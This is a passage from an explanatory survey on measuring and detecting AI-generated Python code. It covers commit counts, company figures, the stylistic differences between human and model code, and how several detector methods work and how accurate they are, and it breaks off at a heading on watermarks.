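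The number of AI-generated commits a researcher finds depends heavily on how they search for labels. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched an archive of more than 180 million repositories. By combining several methods, they found 850,157 commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the archive's October 2025 edition. Searching only for commits that listed the agent's account as the author found 28,154 of them, about one in thirty.

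Different tools also leave different kinds of traces. OpenAI's agent Codex had the most pull requests of any agent, but Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 of its commits in the same edition. By December 2024, the editor Cursor had left configuration files in 28,909 projects but no labeled commits. Counting only pull requests would have missed 79% of the projects where Khosravani and Mockus found Claude Code through commits.

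Even counts of a single label differ between studies. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reports 7,786,771 commits with the Claude label over 13 months, from 185,517 authors. That is about nine times the 886,122 that Khosravani and Mockus had by April 2026. The choice of source probably explains much of the gap, since the larger count comes from GitHub's public record of events and the smaller one from an archive from which Khosravani and Mockus removed duplicate copies of projects.

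### Company statements and surveys

The highest figures come from companies describing their own code. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that Google put the AI-generated share of its new code at 25% in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that Meta was aiming for a similar level by the middle of 2026.

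A company can log what its own tools produce, so it may know more about its AI use than outsiders could learn from a detector. But its figure depends on what it counts as AI-generated. In an earlier statement, Google wrote that AI "helps generate" 30% of new code, which could cover anything from a completed line to a whole program. Outsiders cannot check the count, and a company that sells AI models has an incentive to report a large number.

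EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports the Google figure alongside a survey by the code-checking company Sonar. The 1,149 professionals surveyed estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. They had to recall a year's work and decide for themselves what "significantly" meant.

| Source | What the figure counts | Date | Figure |
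|---|---|---|---|
| Daniotti and colleagues | New or mostly rewritten open-source Python functions, US | End of 2024 | 29% |
| Robbes and colleagues | GitHub projects with traces of a coding agent | February 2026 | 22–29% |
| Sonar survey, in EconoTimes | Respondents' own code, generated or significantly assisted | 2025 | 42% |
| Google, in The Decoder | New code at Google | April 2026 | 75% |

The first two figures look alike by coincidence, since one is a share of functions and the other a share of projects. Daniotti and colleagues' 29% is close to what Microsoft and Amazon have claimed. They find this somewhat reassuring, but it is weak support because the definitions are so loose. Every series that covers more than one date trends upward, except the uncorrected one from Ji and colleagues, and models almost certainly now write a much larger share of new code than in 2024. No one has measured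 the share of Python that models write across the industry for late 2026.

### Filtering datasets by origin

Researchers who need purely human code have to remove machine-generated code from a collection. Khosravani and Mockus note that generated code may degrade the training data of future models, so anyone training a new model also has a reason to remove it.

In practice, researchers filter by date to find human-written code. The software consultancy Scott Logic built a dataset for testing detectors and took its human code from repositories archived before tools like Copilot came out (*Lessons on data quality*, 2024). An archived repository is closed to changes, so nobody could have added newer code later. Ji and colleagues needed human comments to set the thresholds of their comment detectors, and kept only those from files last modified before 2021. Mao and colleagues set the cutoff at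 each project's first known use of AI, which allows more recent code but can let in undeclared AI use.

A detector could do the filtering instead, and would keep recent code in the collection. Suppose it has the error rates from the example above and the collection holds 3,000 machine-generated and 7,000 human functions. Removing everything it flags leaves 300 machine-generated and 6,650 human functions, so the machine-generated share drops from 30% to 4.3%. The filtered collection might be good enough for training a model, but it would be a poor choice for testing detectors. The 350 discarded human functions are the ones that look most like a model's work, so the test would be easier than classifying real code.

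Filtering by date avoids that bias but leaves only old code. If a detector's examples of human-written code all date from 2018, none of them contain the `match` statement, which Python added in 2021, and the detector may mistake newer human habits for signs of machine-generated code.

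## What human and machine Python look like

Most of the differences that researchers have measured between human and machine Python are in details that do not affect how a program runs, such as variable names and the number of blank lines between loops. These are differences between averages over thousands of programs, and many individual programs do not fit them.

### Names, comments and type hints

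One of the largest comparisons, *Distinguishing LLM-generated from Human-written Code by Contrastive Learning* (2024), started from about 337,000 human-written Python functions on GitHub. In April 2023 its researchers gave ChatGPT the docstring of each function and asked for an implementation. After they dropped the empty, incomplete and failed answers, about 288,000 pairs remained.

| Average per Python function | Human | ChatGPT |
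|---|---|---|
| Lines, without blank lines and comments | 13.7 | 8.1 |
| Tokens | 104 | 57 |
| Independent paths through the code | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Characters in the function's name | 13.6 | 17.6 |

In a sample the researchers read by hand, about 95% of ChatGPT's function names came from words in the docstring. For the docstring "Add a request, response pair to this cassette", ChatGPT named the function `add_request_response_pair`, while the programmer had named it `append`. ChatGPT also gave nearly all its variables informative names, while people more often used private abbreviations such as `s_id` for `submission_id`.

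Some of these differences come from the experiment's setup. The programmer could write `append` because the surrounding project made clear what was being appended and where, but ChatGPT was given only one sentence. Missing context also helps explain the short functions, since about 14% of ChatGPT's answers in the sample were skeletons with comments like "replace with your implementation". A coding agent that can read the whole project may produce names and function lengths closer to the human ones.

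Long names do appear in other settings, though. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *code_transformed*, compared human contest solutions with those of newer models, including GPT-4.1. The models tended to write longer function names and to prefer snake_case, which joins words with underscores. Most also avoided single-letter names and names ending in digits. Tamura and Tsugawa (2026), in *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, looked at GitHub projects created in September 2025. Projects whose commit messages mentioned a tool such as Claude or Copilot tended to have longer names than the rest, although a mention does not prove that the tool wrote the code.

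The number of comments is a less dependable sign. *Between Lines of Code* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that CodeLlama wrote many more comments than people did, but only at a high temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Code via Approximated Task Conditioning* (Ashkenazi, Brenner and colleagues, 2025) found that people and models both used comments frequently in solutions to a set of contest-style problems. A comment's content can be a far better sign, for example when it is an instruction to the user that somebody forgot to delete.

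Type hints are notes such as `text: str`, which tells a reader that `text` should be a string. Python ignores them when the program runs. They look suspicious in a ten-line homework script but ordinary in a professional project. Neither Shi and colleagues nor the whitespace study described below measured them separately, so it is hard to say how strong they are as evidence.

### Blank lines and spacing

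Shi and colleagues took 10,000 Python functions from GitHub and had CodeLlama write its own version of each from the first line and comment. For every token in both versions, they then recorded the logarithm of the probability CodeLlama assigned to it, given the tokens before it. A value closer to zero means the token was easier to predict.

| Kind of token | Machine | Human | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
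| Spaces and line breaks | −1.13 | −2.74 | 1.61 |
| Comments | −1.50 | −3.03 | 1.53 |
| Operators, such as `+` | −0.94 | −1.84 | 0.90 |
| Keywords, such as `for` | −1.70 | −2.13 | 0.43 |
| Names | −0.46 | −0.87 | 0.42 |
| All tokens | −0.83 | −1.66 | 0.83 |

With natural logarithms, a gap of 1.61 means that the model typically gave its own spacing about five times the probability it gave a person's. For names the factor is only 1.5, even though programmers have the most freedom in choosing them. Once a programmer has chosen a name, they have to repeat it, and the repetitions are easy to predict.

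People are less consistent about spacing. One human function in the study has spaces around `*` and `+` but none around `/`, and another has blank lines between only some of its blocks. Some people are consistent, though, and Shi and colleagues show a human function with regular spaces and blank lines that their own detector and the two strongest alternatives all classified as machine-generated.

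The gaps in the table are probably larger than they would be in practice. CodeLlama scored its own output, and a low temperature kept that output predictable. Someone checking homework seldom knows which model to use for scoring or the temperature at which the code was generated.

Nirob, Ehsan and colleagues (2026), in *Whitespaces Don't Lie*, reached a similar conclusion about spacing by a different method. They measured simple properties of 600,000 samples, most of them Python, and trained a classifier made of many decision trees. Then they ranked the properties by how much each helped the trees separate human-written from machine-generated code. The average number of spaces at the start of a line ranked first, followed by the average number of tabs there, the share of blank lines and the depth of the syntax tree. Their classifier did extremely well on samples from the same collection.

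The ranking shows how useful each property is but not whether a high value suggests a human or a model, and Nirob and colleagues publish no averages for the two classes. Tabs are the easiest to interpret. Python's official style guide recommends four spaces, which models nearly always use, so a tab most likely indicates a human author. Leading spaces are harder to interpret because nested loops also add them, so a classifier that relies on them may partly be sorting programs by what they do.

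### Error handling and structure

Generated functions often check their input before using it. In Shi and colleagues' lists of the 50 most common tokens, `raise` and `isinstance` rank higher for machine code than for human code, and `TypeError` and `ValueError` appear only in the machine list. Programs use all four to reject bad input. `try` and `except`, which programs use to recover from errors, appear only in the human list, so "more error handling" is too broad a description, at least for CodeLlama. *Assessing the Promise and Pitfalls of ChatGPT for Automated Code Generation* (2023), an older comparison of 262 programs, reports that ChatGPT handles errors better than people do and tends to divide programs into smaller parts.

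Results about complexity contradict each other. In the table of averages above, ChatGPT's functions have fewer paths than the human ones. Xu and colleagues used the same measure on contest problems and found that every model they tested wrote more complex Python than people. The most likely reason is that the human code came from different sources. A function in a real project has to handle that project's special cases, while a contest entry only has to pass the tests. So a teacher who has read that AI code is simple, or that it is complicated, could be misled.

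ChatGPT's 288,000 functions contain about 63,000 different tokens, and the human ones contain about 74,000. This difference is weak evidence that ChatGPT's code is more monotonous, because the human functions are nearly twice as long, and longer texts contain more different words whoever writes them. Shi and colleagues have better evidence because they tracked how vocabulary grows with the amount of code. It grew more slowly for CodeLlama at the low temperature.

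*Beyond Functional Correctness* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed catalog of style differences between human and model-written Python. Three experienced Python programmers compared solutions by GPT-4 and four small code models, line by line, with human solutions to the same tasks. They identified 24 types of difference in formatting, naming and comments, choice of expressions, control flow, and protection against faults. Of 1,557 distinct model solutions that passed the tests, only 73 matched the human version in style.

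That number is less impressive than it looks because two people who solve the same task will also differ in style, and the study did not compare people with each other. The finding that the five models resembled one another, with some variation in formatting, is more useful for detection. If each model had its own unrelated style, a detector would have no common machine style to learn.

### Formatters, style guides and prompts

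A formatter rewrites the layout of a program by fixed rules without changing what the program does. Oedingen, Engelhardt and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT Code Detection*, ran the popular formatter Black over about 31,000 human and ChatGPT solutions. Accuracy fell from 88% to 80% for the best classifier that used only layout, such as empty lines and the length of the longest line, and from 98% to 94% for the best one that used all the tokens.

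Black replaces tabs and evens out the spaces around operators, so it removes those clues. It keeps names, the wording of comments, and most single blank lines inside a function. Those blank lines may be why layout alone still worked fairly well.

A style guide makes people write more like models. If a project requires snake_case, docstrings and type hints, its human-written code will have all of them, so they no longer help distinguish it from generated code. The projects from which Wang, Jiang and colleagues took their tasks had no specific style requirements, so stricter projects might show smaller differences between human and generated code.

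The person using the model can also change the prompt. Wang, Jiang and colleagues tried several prompts meant to improve style, which made the code only slightly more readable and robust, and somewhat less concise. Those prompts asked for better code, but a cheating student wants code that looks human-written. The student can target two of the best-known signs of machine-written code with a one-sentence request for short names and no comments.

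Giving the model human code to revise has a larger effect. Xu and colleagues had six models solve contest problems from scratch and then again by revising a correct human solution. They compared the words in each result with those in the human solution, on a scale where 0 means no words in common and 1 means the same words in the same proportions. For Python, the similarity was 0.21 to 0.27 when the models started from scratch and 0.50 to 0.85 when they revised the human solution. Code that a model has rewritten can keep much of its first author's style, which is one reason hybrid code is hard to label.

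### Forced tokens and free choices

Suppose the task is to read a file with a name and a whole-number score on each line, separated by a comma, and return the scores by name. A person in a hurry might write:

```python
def load(fn):
    d = {}
    for line in open(fn):
        k, v = line.split(",")
        d[k] = int(v)
    return d
```

A model might produce:

```python
def load_scores(file_path: str) -> dict[str, int]:
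    """Load names and scores from a comma-separated file."""
    scores = {}

    with open(file_path, "r") as file:
        for line in file:
            name, score = line.strip().split(",")
            scores[name] = int(score)

    return scores
```

Both versions are invented, and plenty of people write like the second. Here they are again, with marks around the places where the writer could easily have done something else:

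```text
def «load»(«fn»):
    «d» = {}
    «for» «line» in open(fn):
        «k», v = line.«split»(",")
        d[k] = int(v)
    return d

def «load_scores»(«file_path»«:» str) -> dict[str, int]:
    «"""Load names and scores from a comma-separated file."""»
    «scores» = {}
    «blank line»
    «with» open(file_path«,» "r") as «file»:
        for «line» in file:
            «name», score = line.«strip»().split(",")
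            scores[name] = int(score)
    «blank line»
    return scores
```

Python's grammar requires the brackets and colons, and the task requires the comma in quotation marks and the conversion with `int`. Other tokens follow from earlier choices. After `k,` the next token is almost certainly `v`, and a function that has filled `d` has to return `d`. The marked colon in the second version reflects the decision to use type hints, and the rest of the hints follow from that decision. The marked comma reflects the decision to spell out `"r"`, which is the default.

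By this count, 7 of the 39 tokens in the first version were free, and 11 of the 60 in the second, excluding blank lines and counting the docstring as one token. Another programmer might classify a few tokens differently. Not all the free tokens help tell the two writers apart, since both chose `line`.

Entropy puts a number on this freedom. If a language model gives the possible next tokens the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy at that point is

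*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …).

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm, ln, is measured in nats. If a colon has a probability of 99% and one other token has the remaining 1%, the entropy is 0.06 nats. If ten names are equally likely, it is 2.3 nats. Ye, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering LLM-Generated Code*, estimated that more than 70% of the tokens in code have an entropy below 1, while the tokens in ordinary prose vary much more. At a low-entropy point, a person and a model will nearly always write the same token, so it provides almost no evidence of who wrote the code.

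Ashkenazi and colleagues compared code and prose. For code, they used human and CodeLlama solutions to problems from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems for beginners. For prose, they used short stories that people and Llama 3.1 wrote from the same prompts. They cut every text to 200 characters and calculated its average entropy under the model that had written the machine version. The human and machine values separated fairly well for stories but overlapped heavily for code.

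The overlap shrank when the model also received the description of the task. One example is a function that checks whether two numbers have opposite signs by computing `x ^ y`. Without the description, a model can't predict whether a plus sign, a minus sign or something else will follow `x`, and its prediction is just as uncertain when another model wrote the line. This uncertainty about the code's purpose hides the smaller differences in how people and models write it. When the description is included, more of the remaining uncertainty is about style.

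A 200-character limit is short enough to cut off `load_scores` right after the line `for line in file:`. Ashkenazi and colleagues built a method on this idea, and in a later test on longer problems, it worked better as the code got longer.

### How small pieces of evidence add up

Nats can also measure evidence. Suppose that a model would choose a certain token with a probability of 22% and a person with a probability of 18%. The ratio is 1.22, and its natural logarithm is 0.2, so seeing the token gives 0.2 nats of evidence for the model. The logarithms add when the choices are independent. If each free token contributes 0.2 nats, then

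likelihood ratio = *e*^(0.2 × number of free tokens).

| Free tokens | Total evidence | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 nats | 1.2 |
| 10 | 2 nats | 7.4 |
| 100 | 20 nats | 485 million |

A ratio of 7.4 means that a model's habits are 7.4 times as likely as a person's to produce the code. If one submission in ten is machine-generated, a submission with this ratio still has only a 45% chance of being machine-generated. A ratio of 485 million would make it almost certain at any realistic base rate.

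The last row is far too optimistic because the choices in a program are not independent. Somebody who writes one descriptive name will probably write twenty, and the twentieth adds very little evidence to the first. If a hundred free tokens reflect only ten separate habits, the ratio drops back to 7.4. A single instruction in a prompt can also reverse a whole group of choices.

One of Oedingen and colleagues' classifiers adds up evidence in this way, treating the tokens as independent. It used an average of 144 tokens per program and was right 88% of the time. If even a hundred of those tokens had each carried 0.2 nats of independent evidence, it would hardly ever have been wrong. Most tokens must therefore carry less evidence than that or repeat evidence from other tokens.

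### Why the two styles do not stay apart

Models learned to write Python from code that people wrote, so they picked up human conventions along with the grammar. If a model reproduced the full range of human code in the right proportions, its output would be impossible to detect, because every token would be equally probable from either source. Code from actual models differs from human code mainly in being too regular. Shi and colleagues found that the difference in length and vocabulary narrows at higher temperatures.

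Public code has moved toward the models' style. Xu and colleagues examined 22,074 GitHub repositories linked to research papers and found that the share of Python function names in snake_case rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025, while single-letter variable names became less common. Some of these trends began before chatbots were in wide use, so the models may only have sped them up.

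Tamura and Tsugawa found a related change across six programming languages, including Python. Recent projects differ less from one another in their naming than older ones do, and in several of the languages the drop becomes visible around 2023 and 2024. But in five of the six languages, programmers who are close to each other in the collaboration network still name things more alike than those who are further apart.

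Neither study can show whether people have changed their habits or have published more generated code. A change in habits would be a bigger problem for detection, because if people start to write `max_length` where they used to write `ml`, the name loses its value as evidence even in code that no model has touched.

Machine-written Python changes as new models come out. The study of 262 programs from 2023 found that ChatGPT wrote concise code with advanced constructs, while Wang, Jiang and colleagues, who mostly tested small code models, found that generated code made too little use of Python's advanced syntax. An agent that runs its code before handing it over probably produces few of the unfinished skeletons seen in April 2023. Any list of telltale signs should therefore include its date and the names of the models it came from.

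### Whether people can tell by eye

Oedingen and colleagues showed 20 people 20 Python programs each, half of them written by ChatGPT. The participants were right 48.7% of the time. Nobody had taught them this task, but they had about five years of Python experience on average, and most held a master's degree or a doctorate. Individual scores varied widely, as expected with only 20 questions. Someone guessing at random will usually get between 6 and 14 right, so a person who gets 14 may just have been lucky.

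Professional developers did no better. For *Distinguishing LLM-generated from Human-written Code by Contrastive Learning*, 21 developers with three to five years of experience judged 20 Python functions with the comments removed, and their average score was exactly 50%. A second group judged Java functions and averaged 49.75%. Across both languages, participants mistook 59% of ChatGPT's functions for human work and 42% of the human functions for ChatGPT's.

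Their explanations were surprisingly good. One participant wrote that ChatGPT's variable names are relatively long, and several said that its functions do simpler things. Both observations match the researchers' measurements across the whole collection. But a difference of four characters in the average length of a function's name doesn't help much in judging who wrote a single function, because many people choose long names and a model sometimes chooses a short one.

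The instructors and teaching assistants described in the section on student assignments did better, at 69%. They judged solutions to only four assignments, and knowing the task may have helped them, as it helped the model in the experiment by Ashkenazi and colleagues.

Both tests in which people scored at chance used GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, and neither gave people practice with feedback. A programmer who now reads generated code every day might do better, or might be so used to the style that it looks normal. Still, people in the old tests missed evidence that was in the code, since a classifier trained on the same collection of functions, again without comments, was right 97% of the time.

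## How detectors work

A detector combines many small differences in style into one score. Some methods learn to do this from thousands of programs of known origin. Others, called zero-shot detectors, need no labeled examples and rely on a language model that scores or rewrites the code. Watermarking works only if the software running the model marked the code during generation. Most of the results below come from testing each method on code similar to what it was built or tuned on, and results on unfamiliar code are usually worse.

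### Classifiers on measured style

A style classifier starts by turning a program into a list of measurements. For the two invented functions in the previous section, part of the list would be:

| Measurement | `load` | `load_scores` |
|---|---|---|
| Share of blank lines | 0% | 20% |
| Average length of the names the writer chose | 2.2 characters | 6.1 characters |
| Average spaces at the start of a non-blank line | 4.7 | 6.0 |
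| Docstring | no | yes |

The developer then takes the same measurements from many labeled programs and trains a classifier on them. A decision tree sorts programs with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than 12% of the lines are blank. The training procedure picks the questions that best separate the two classes. A random forest trains many trees on random samples of the data and averages their predictions.

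The whitespace classifier by Nirob and colleagues, a random forest, had a ROC AUC of 0.995 on 100,000 test samples from the same collection as its training data. Its precision of 96.1% and accuracy of 97.0% on those samples imply a false-positive rate of about 4%. At that rate, there could be about 12 false alarms in a course with 300 honest submissions, even if the students' code closely resembled the training data.

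The method needs plenty of labeled code, but it can run on an ordinary laptop. Its verdicts are also fairly easy to explain. A student can check that a fifth of her lines are blank, and can object that she learned to space her code that way. But a forest combines the predictions of many trees, so the ranking of its measurements shows which mattered most on average and may not apply to the program in dispute.

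### Fine-tuned code encoders

GraphCodeBERT, the model Daniotti and colleagues used, is an encoder, which turns a program into a list of numbers called an embedding. A classifier can use these numbers in place of hand-picked measurements. CodeBERT, another encoder, was trained on code paired with English descriptions, and its embeddings have 768 numbers. GraphCodeBERT also receives the program's data flow, meaning which variables get their values from which others. UniXcoder was trained on comments and syntax trees as well as code.

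Nirob and colleagues tried this on the same samples, training a simple classifier on CodeBERT's embeddings without changing CodeBERT itself. The ROC AUC was 0.994, almost the same as the random forest's. Precision was slightly higher, at 96.9%, but the classifier caught about 96% of the machine-generated code, compared with about 98% for the forest. On familiar data, counting spaces and blank lines worked as well as using a pretrained encoder.

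Fine-tuning goes further and adjusts the encoder itself. *Distinguishing LLM-generated from Human-written Code by Contrastive Learning* did this with UniXcoder, using a training objective that pulls embeddings of the same class together and pushes the two classes apart. For a function *f*, a second embedding *f*⁺ from the same class and an embedding *f*⁻ from the other class, the objective is to minimize

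loss = max(distance(*f*, *f*⁺) − distance(*f*, *f*⁻) + ε, 0),

where ε is a margin, set to 1. If the two distances are 0.4 and 0.9, the loss is 0.5, and training moves the embeddings further apart. Once the second distance reaches 1.4, the loss is zero. The researchers obtained *f*⁺ by passing the same function through the encoder twice with different random parts switched off.

They tested the detector on a held-out tenth of their 288,000 pairs of Python functions, and it was right 99.2% of the time. The contrastive step contributed little, raising F1 from 0.986 to 0.992. Training on labeled examples made a far bigger difference. An old OpenAI detector for GPT-2 prose was right 60.6% of the time on these functions without further training, and 98.6% of the time after training on the labeled examples.

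All the machine-generated functions in that test came from one version of ChatGPT and one prompt template. A detector could learn the patterns of that setup, such as taking a function's name from its docstring, and still do badly on code from other models or prompts.

Dihan and Muhtasim (2026), in *LLMSniffer*, worked with much less data. They removed the comments from 1,278 CodeChef solutions, half of them by GPT-4, then trained GraphCodeBERT with a contrastive method and fitted a classifier. It was 94.65% accurate on 318 further solutions. The style classifier by Idialu and colleagues had reached 91% on this benchmark, so the improvement is equivalent to classifying about 12 more programs correctly out of 318. This is encouraging, but not a large gain on such a small test.

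Fine-tuning an encoder takes a graphics card, but one was enough for each of these projects. Classifying a program afterward is quick. Dihan and Muhtasim's detector reads at most 512 tokens, so it ignores the end of a long file. The main weakness is that nobody can say what the 768 numbers mean. The detector returns only a label and a probability, so an accused person has nothing specific to dispute.

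### Probability scores

A language model can score code as well as write it, as CodeLlama did in the previous section's comparison of tokens. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens gives the probability of the whole program, which is an extremely small number, so researchers add up their logarithms instead:

log *p*(*x*) = log *p*(*x*₁) + log *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) + log *p*(*x*₃ | *x*₁, *x*₂) + …

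The vertical bar means "given". If a line has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, its log-probability is −0.11 − 0.69 − 2.30 = −3.10.

The simplest detector flags any program whose average log-probability per token is above a threshold. However, a program can also score high because the task is easy and everyone solves it in the same way. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, reduced this problem by comparing each text with altered copies of itself. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) sums up their procedure in three steps: perturb, score and compare. A second model blanks out some of the words and fills the gaps, the scoring model rates the original and all the copies, and the detector computes

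*d*(*x*) = log *p*(*x*) − average of log *p*(altered copies of *x*).

Suppose a text has a log-probability of −40 and its altered copies average −52. The score is the difference, 12, which points to a model. If another text has −60 and its copies average −61, the score is only 1. A model tends to produce wording with close to the highest probability it could assign, so almost any change makes the text less likely. People's wording doesn't follow the model's probabilities in this way, so a change may raise or lower the probability. Mitchell and colleagues also divide the score by the standard deviation of the copies' log-probabilities.

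With 100 altered copies per article, their method had a ROC AUC of 0.95 on fake news written by a model with 20 billion parameters, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier zero-shot method. It does much worse on code. Ye and colleagues replaced the gap-filling model with one trained on code and tested the method on solutions to two sets of Python problems, APPS and the easier MBPP. The average ROC AUC was about 0.60 on both. Since most tokens in code are forced, a gap-filling model will often put back the original token. If it puts in a different one, the code may break, and the probability falls whether a person or a model wrote the original.

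*DetectCodeGPT*, the detector that Shi and colleagues built, changes only the spacing of the code. For each copy, it either inserts extra spaces at half of the possible places, an average of three per place, or adds blank lines after half of the lines, an average of two each time. The choice between the two is random. Nobody runs the copies, so a stray space that breaks Python's indentation doesn't matter. A few lines of ordinary code can make these changes, so no second model is necessary.

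The score uses ranks instead of probabilities. The token that the model considers most likely has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on. The detector divides the average log rank of the altered copies by the log rank of the original:

score = average log rank of the copies / log rank of the original.

In Shi and colleagues' comparison of human code with CodeLlama's, the average log rank was 0.32 for the machine code and 0.81 for the human code. If extra spacing added 0.4 to both (an invented figure), the scores, which are the new log rank divided by the original, would be 2.25 for the machine code and about 1.5 for the human code. The same increase has a larger relative effect on the machine code because that code was more regular to begin with.

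Shi and colleagues tested DetectCodeGPT on Python functions generated by six small code models. They cut each function to 128 tokens and made 50 altered copies of it. DetectCodeGPT's average ROC AUC was 0.83, compared with 0.77 for the plain log rank and 0.64 for DetectGPT. Its performance depended heavily on the models' sampling temperature. On one collection, the ROC AUC for CodeLlama's functions fell from 0.89 at a temperature of 0.2 to 0.67 at 1.0.

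These methods also work best when the scoring model is the one that wrote the code. With StarCoder as the scoring model, DetectCodeGPT's ROC AUC was 0.93 on StarCoder's functions and 0.87 on CodeLlama's. Even a teacher who knows which model a student used may be unable to score with it, because the providers of many commercial models do not release the necessary probabilities. In *Codetector*, Adham, Duwe and Hoos (2026) collected code from 17 models but could use only 16 for scoring, because OpenAI does not release these probabilities for o1-mini.

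Adham and colleagues got better results than Ye and colleagues' test would suggest. Newer zero-shot methods built for prose averaged a ROC AUC of about 0.83 on code, and the best combinations reached 0.97. Adham and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to using fresh samples or new task descriptions instead of well-known benchmark problems. A model may have memorized human solutions to a famous problem, and no detector can tell a repeated solution from the original.

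Scoring a program took about 0.27 seconds on average on an H100, an expensive data-center processor. DetectGPT and DetectCodeGPT run the scoring model once for each copy, so the number of copies largely determines how much computation they need. Shi and colleagues found that 20 copies worked almost as well as 50. Fast-DetectGPT compares each token with alternatives that the model scores at the same position, so it doesn't need whole copies.

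In *CodeVision*, Xu and Sheng (2025) combined probabilities with training. They arranged each token's log-probability in a grid that follows the lines of the program, then trained image classifiers on the grids. The grids preserve layout information that an average discards, but the method loses the main advantage of zero-shot detection, which is that it needs no labeled examples. Xu and Sheng used 28,342 labeled examples in six programming languages.

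A probability detector can show which tokens the scoring model assigned high probability. This only partly explains the detector's result, since the tokens may be predictable because the writer followed the style guide. Someone also has to choose a threshold, and the method doesn't specify how. DetectCodeGPT's default threshold produced the implausible figures for Go-github in the section on large code collections.

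### Asking a model to rewrite the code

Ye and colleagues use rewriting instead of token probabilities. They observed that a language model, when asked to rewrite code, changes machine-generated code less than human-written code. Given `load` from the previous section, a model might well add a `with` statement and replace `fn`, `d` and `k` with longer names. It would probably return `load_scores` almost unchanged.

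The detector removes comments and blank lines from the program, then asks a language model to explain the code and rewrite it. It repeats the request *m* times. A version of GraphCodeBERT turns the original and each rewrite into embeddings *v*, and the score is their average similarity:

score(*x*) = average over the *m* rewrites of cos(*v*(*x*), *v*(rewrite)).

The cosine, cos, is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. Ye and colleagues trained this similarity model on 300,000 pieces of code, which did not need to be labeled as human or machine.

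The rewriting method was tested on Python solutions by CodeLlama, StarChat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With CodeLlama doing the rewriting, eight rewrites per program gave an average ROC AUC of 0.80 on APPS and 0.82 on MBPP, and four rewrites gave 0.78 on both. DetectGPT scored 0.60 on the same problems. The commercial text detector GPTZero scored 0.55 and 0.60, little better than guessing. The generators date from 2023, so these figures are out of date for current models, but the comparison with DetectGPT is still useful.

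The method needs only the text of the rewrites, so it can use a commercial chatbot that doesn't expose its probabilities. It is slow, though, because the model must write an explanation and a complete program every time. Ashkenazi and colleagues measured an average of 6 seconds per MBPP solution with a small model, and the time grows with the length of the program.

A teacher can also put the rewrites next to the submission and discuss them. However, some tasks have only one sensible solution. A model asked to rewrite the two-line `line_count` function from the section on job interviews would hardly change it, whoever wrote it. Renaming, on the other hand, can make generated code look human-written. When Ye and colleagues replaced half of the names in generated programs with meaningless ones, the rewriting model tended to restore sensible names. This made the rewrites less similar to the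 submitted code, and detection fell to the level of guessing.

### Guessing the prompt

As the previous section described, human and machine code are easier to tell apart when the scoring model knows the task. Ashkenazi and colleagues turned this into a detector that works without the original prompt. It first asks CodeLlama to write a task to which the program would be a likely answer. For `load_scores`, that might be "Write a function that reads names and scores from a comma-separated file." It places this task in front of the code, runs the model over both, and records the entropy at every token of the code. With *N* guessed tasks, the score is

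score(*x*) = average over the *N* tasks of the mean entropy of the code's tokens, given the task.

A low score suggests that a model wrote the code. The detector keeps comments in the text because they give information about the task, but leaves them out of the average.

Ashkenazi and colleagues compared their method with others on solutions by seven models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. All of the methods below used the same small version of CodeLlama for scoring:

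| Method | ROC AUC on MBPP | ROC AUC on APPS |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| DetectGPT | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| DetectCodeGPT | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Entropy without a task | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Entropy with four guessed tasks | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The last two rows use the same measure, so the improvement comes almost entirely from the guessed tasks. A vague guess helps less. When the researchers asked the small model to describe the task as a story, it sometimes described the wrong task, and detection got worse.

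Teachers and interviewers set the task, so they can use the original description instead of guessing it, which saves a step and gives slightly better results. With the original description, the ROC AUC was 0.920 on MBPP, compared with 0.919 for a single guess. On APPS, whose descriptions are longer and more detailed, it was 0.925 compared with 0.901.

Despite its high ROC AUC, the detector can wrongly accuse many people. At a false-positive rate of 10%, it caught about 84% of the machine-generated code. If one submission in ten were machine-generated, slightly more than half of the submissions it flagged would be human-written. A stricter threshold would wrongly flag fewer people but catch less machine-generated code.

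The method took about 1 second per MBPP solution, a sixth of the time for rewriting, because it generates only a task description, which is much shorter than the explanation and program that rewriting generates. It needs access to a model's probabilities for all possible next tokens, which in practice requires an open model. Anybody can read the guessed task and judge whether it fits the code, but the entropy score itself explains no more than the other probability scores.

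### Asking a chatbot directly

The easiest method is to paste the code into a chatbot and ask whether an AI wrote it. In an August 2024 test, GPT-4 was given 50 human-written and 50 ChatGPT-generated Python functions. It identified 2 of the generated functions and labeled everything else human, for an accuracy of 52%. On Java, it identified none of the generated functions. A fine-tuned UniXcoder detector built by the same researchers correctly classified 98 of the same 100 Python functions.

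The test was hard because GPT-4 had to answer "True" or "False" with no examples and no room to reason. Models have also improved a lot since then, so a current model might do much better. But it would still be judging style, since a model has no record of the code that it or other models have written for other people.

Asking a chatbot whether a person or a model wrote the code is almost free and requires no technical skill. The chatbot will usually give reasons if asked, but those reasons are generated text and may not be what produced the answer. A teacher relying on this method would first have to test it on code of known origin, as with any other detector, and test it again whenever the chatbot's maker updates the model.

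### Watermarks

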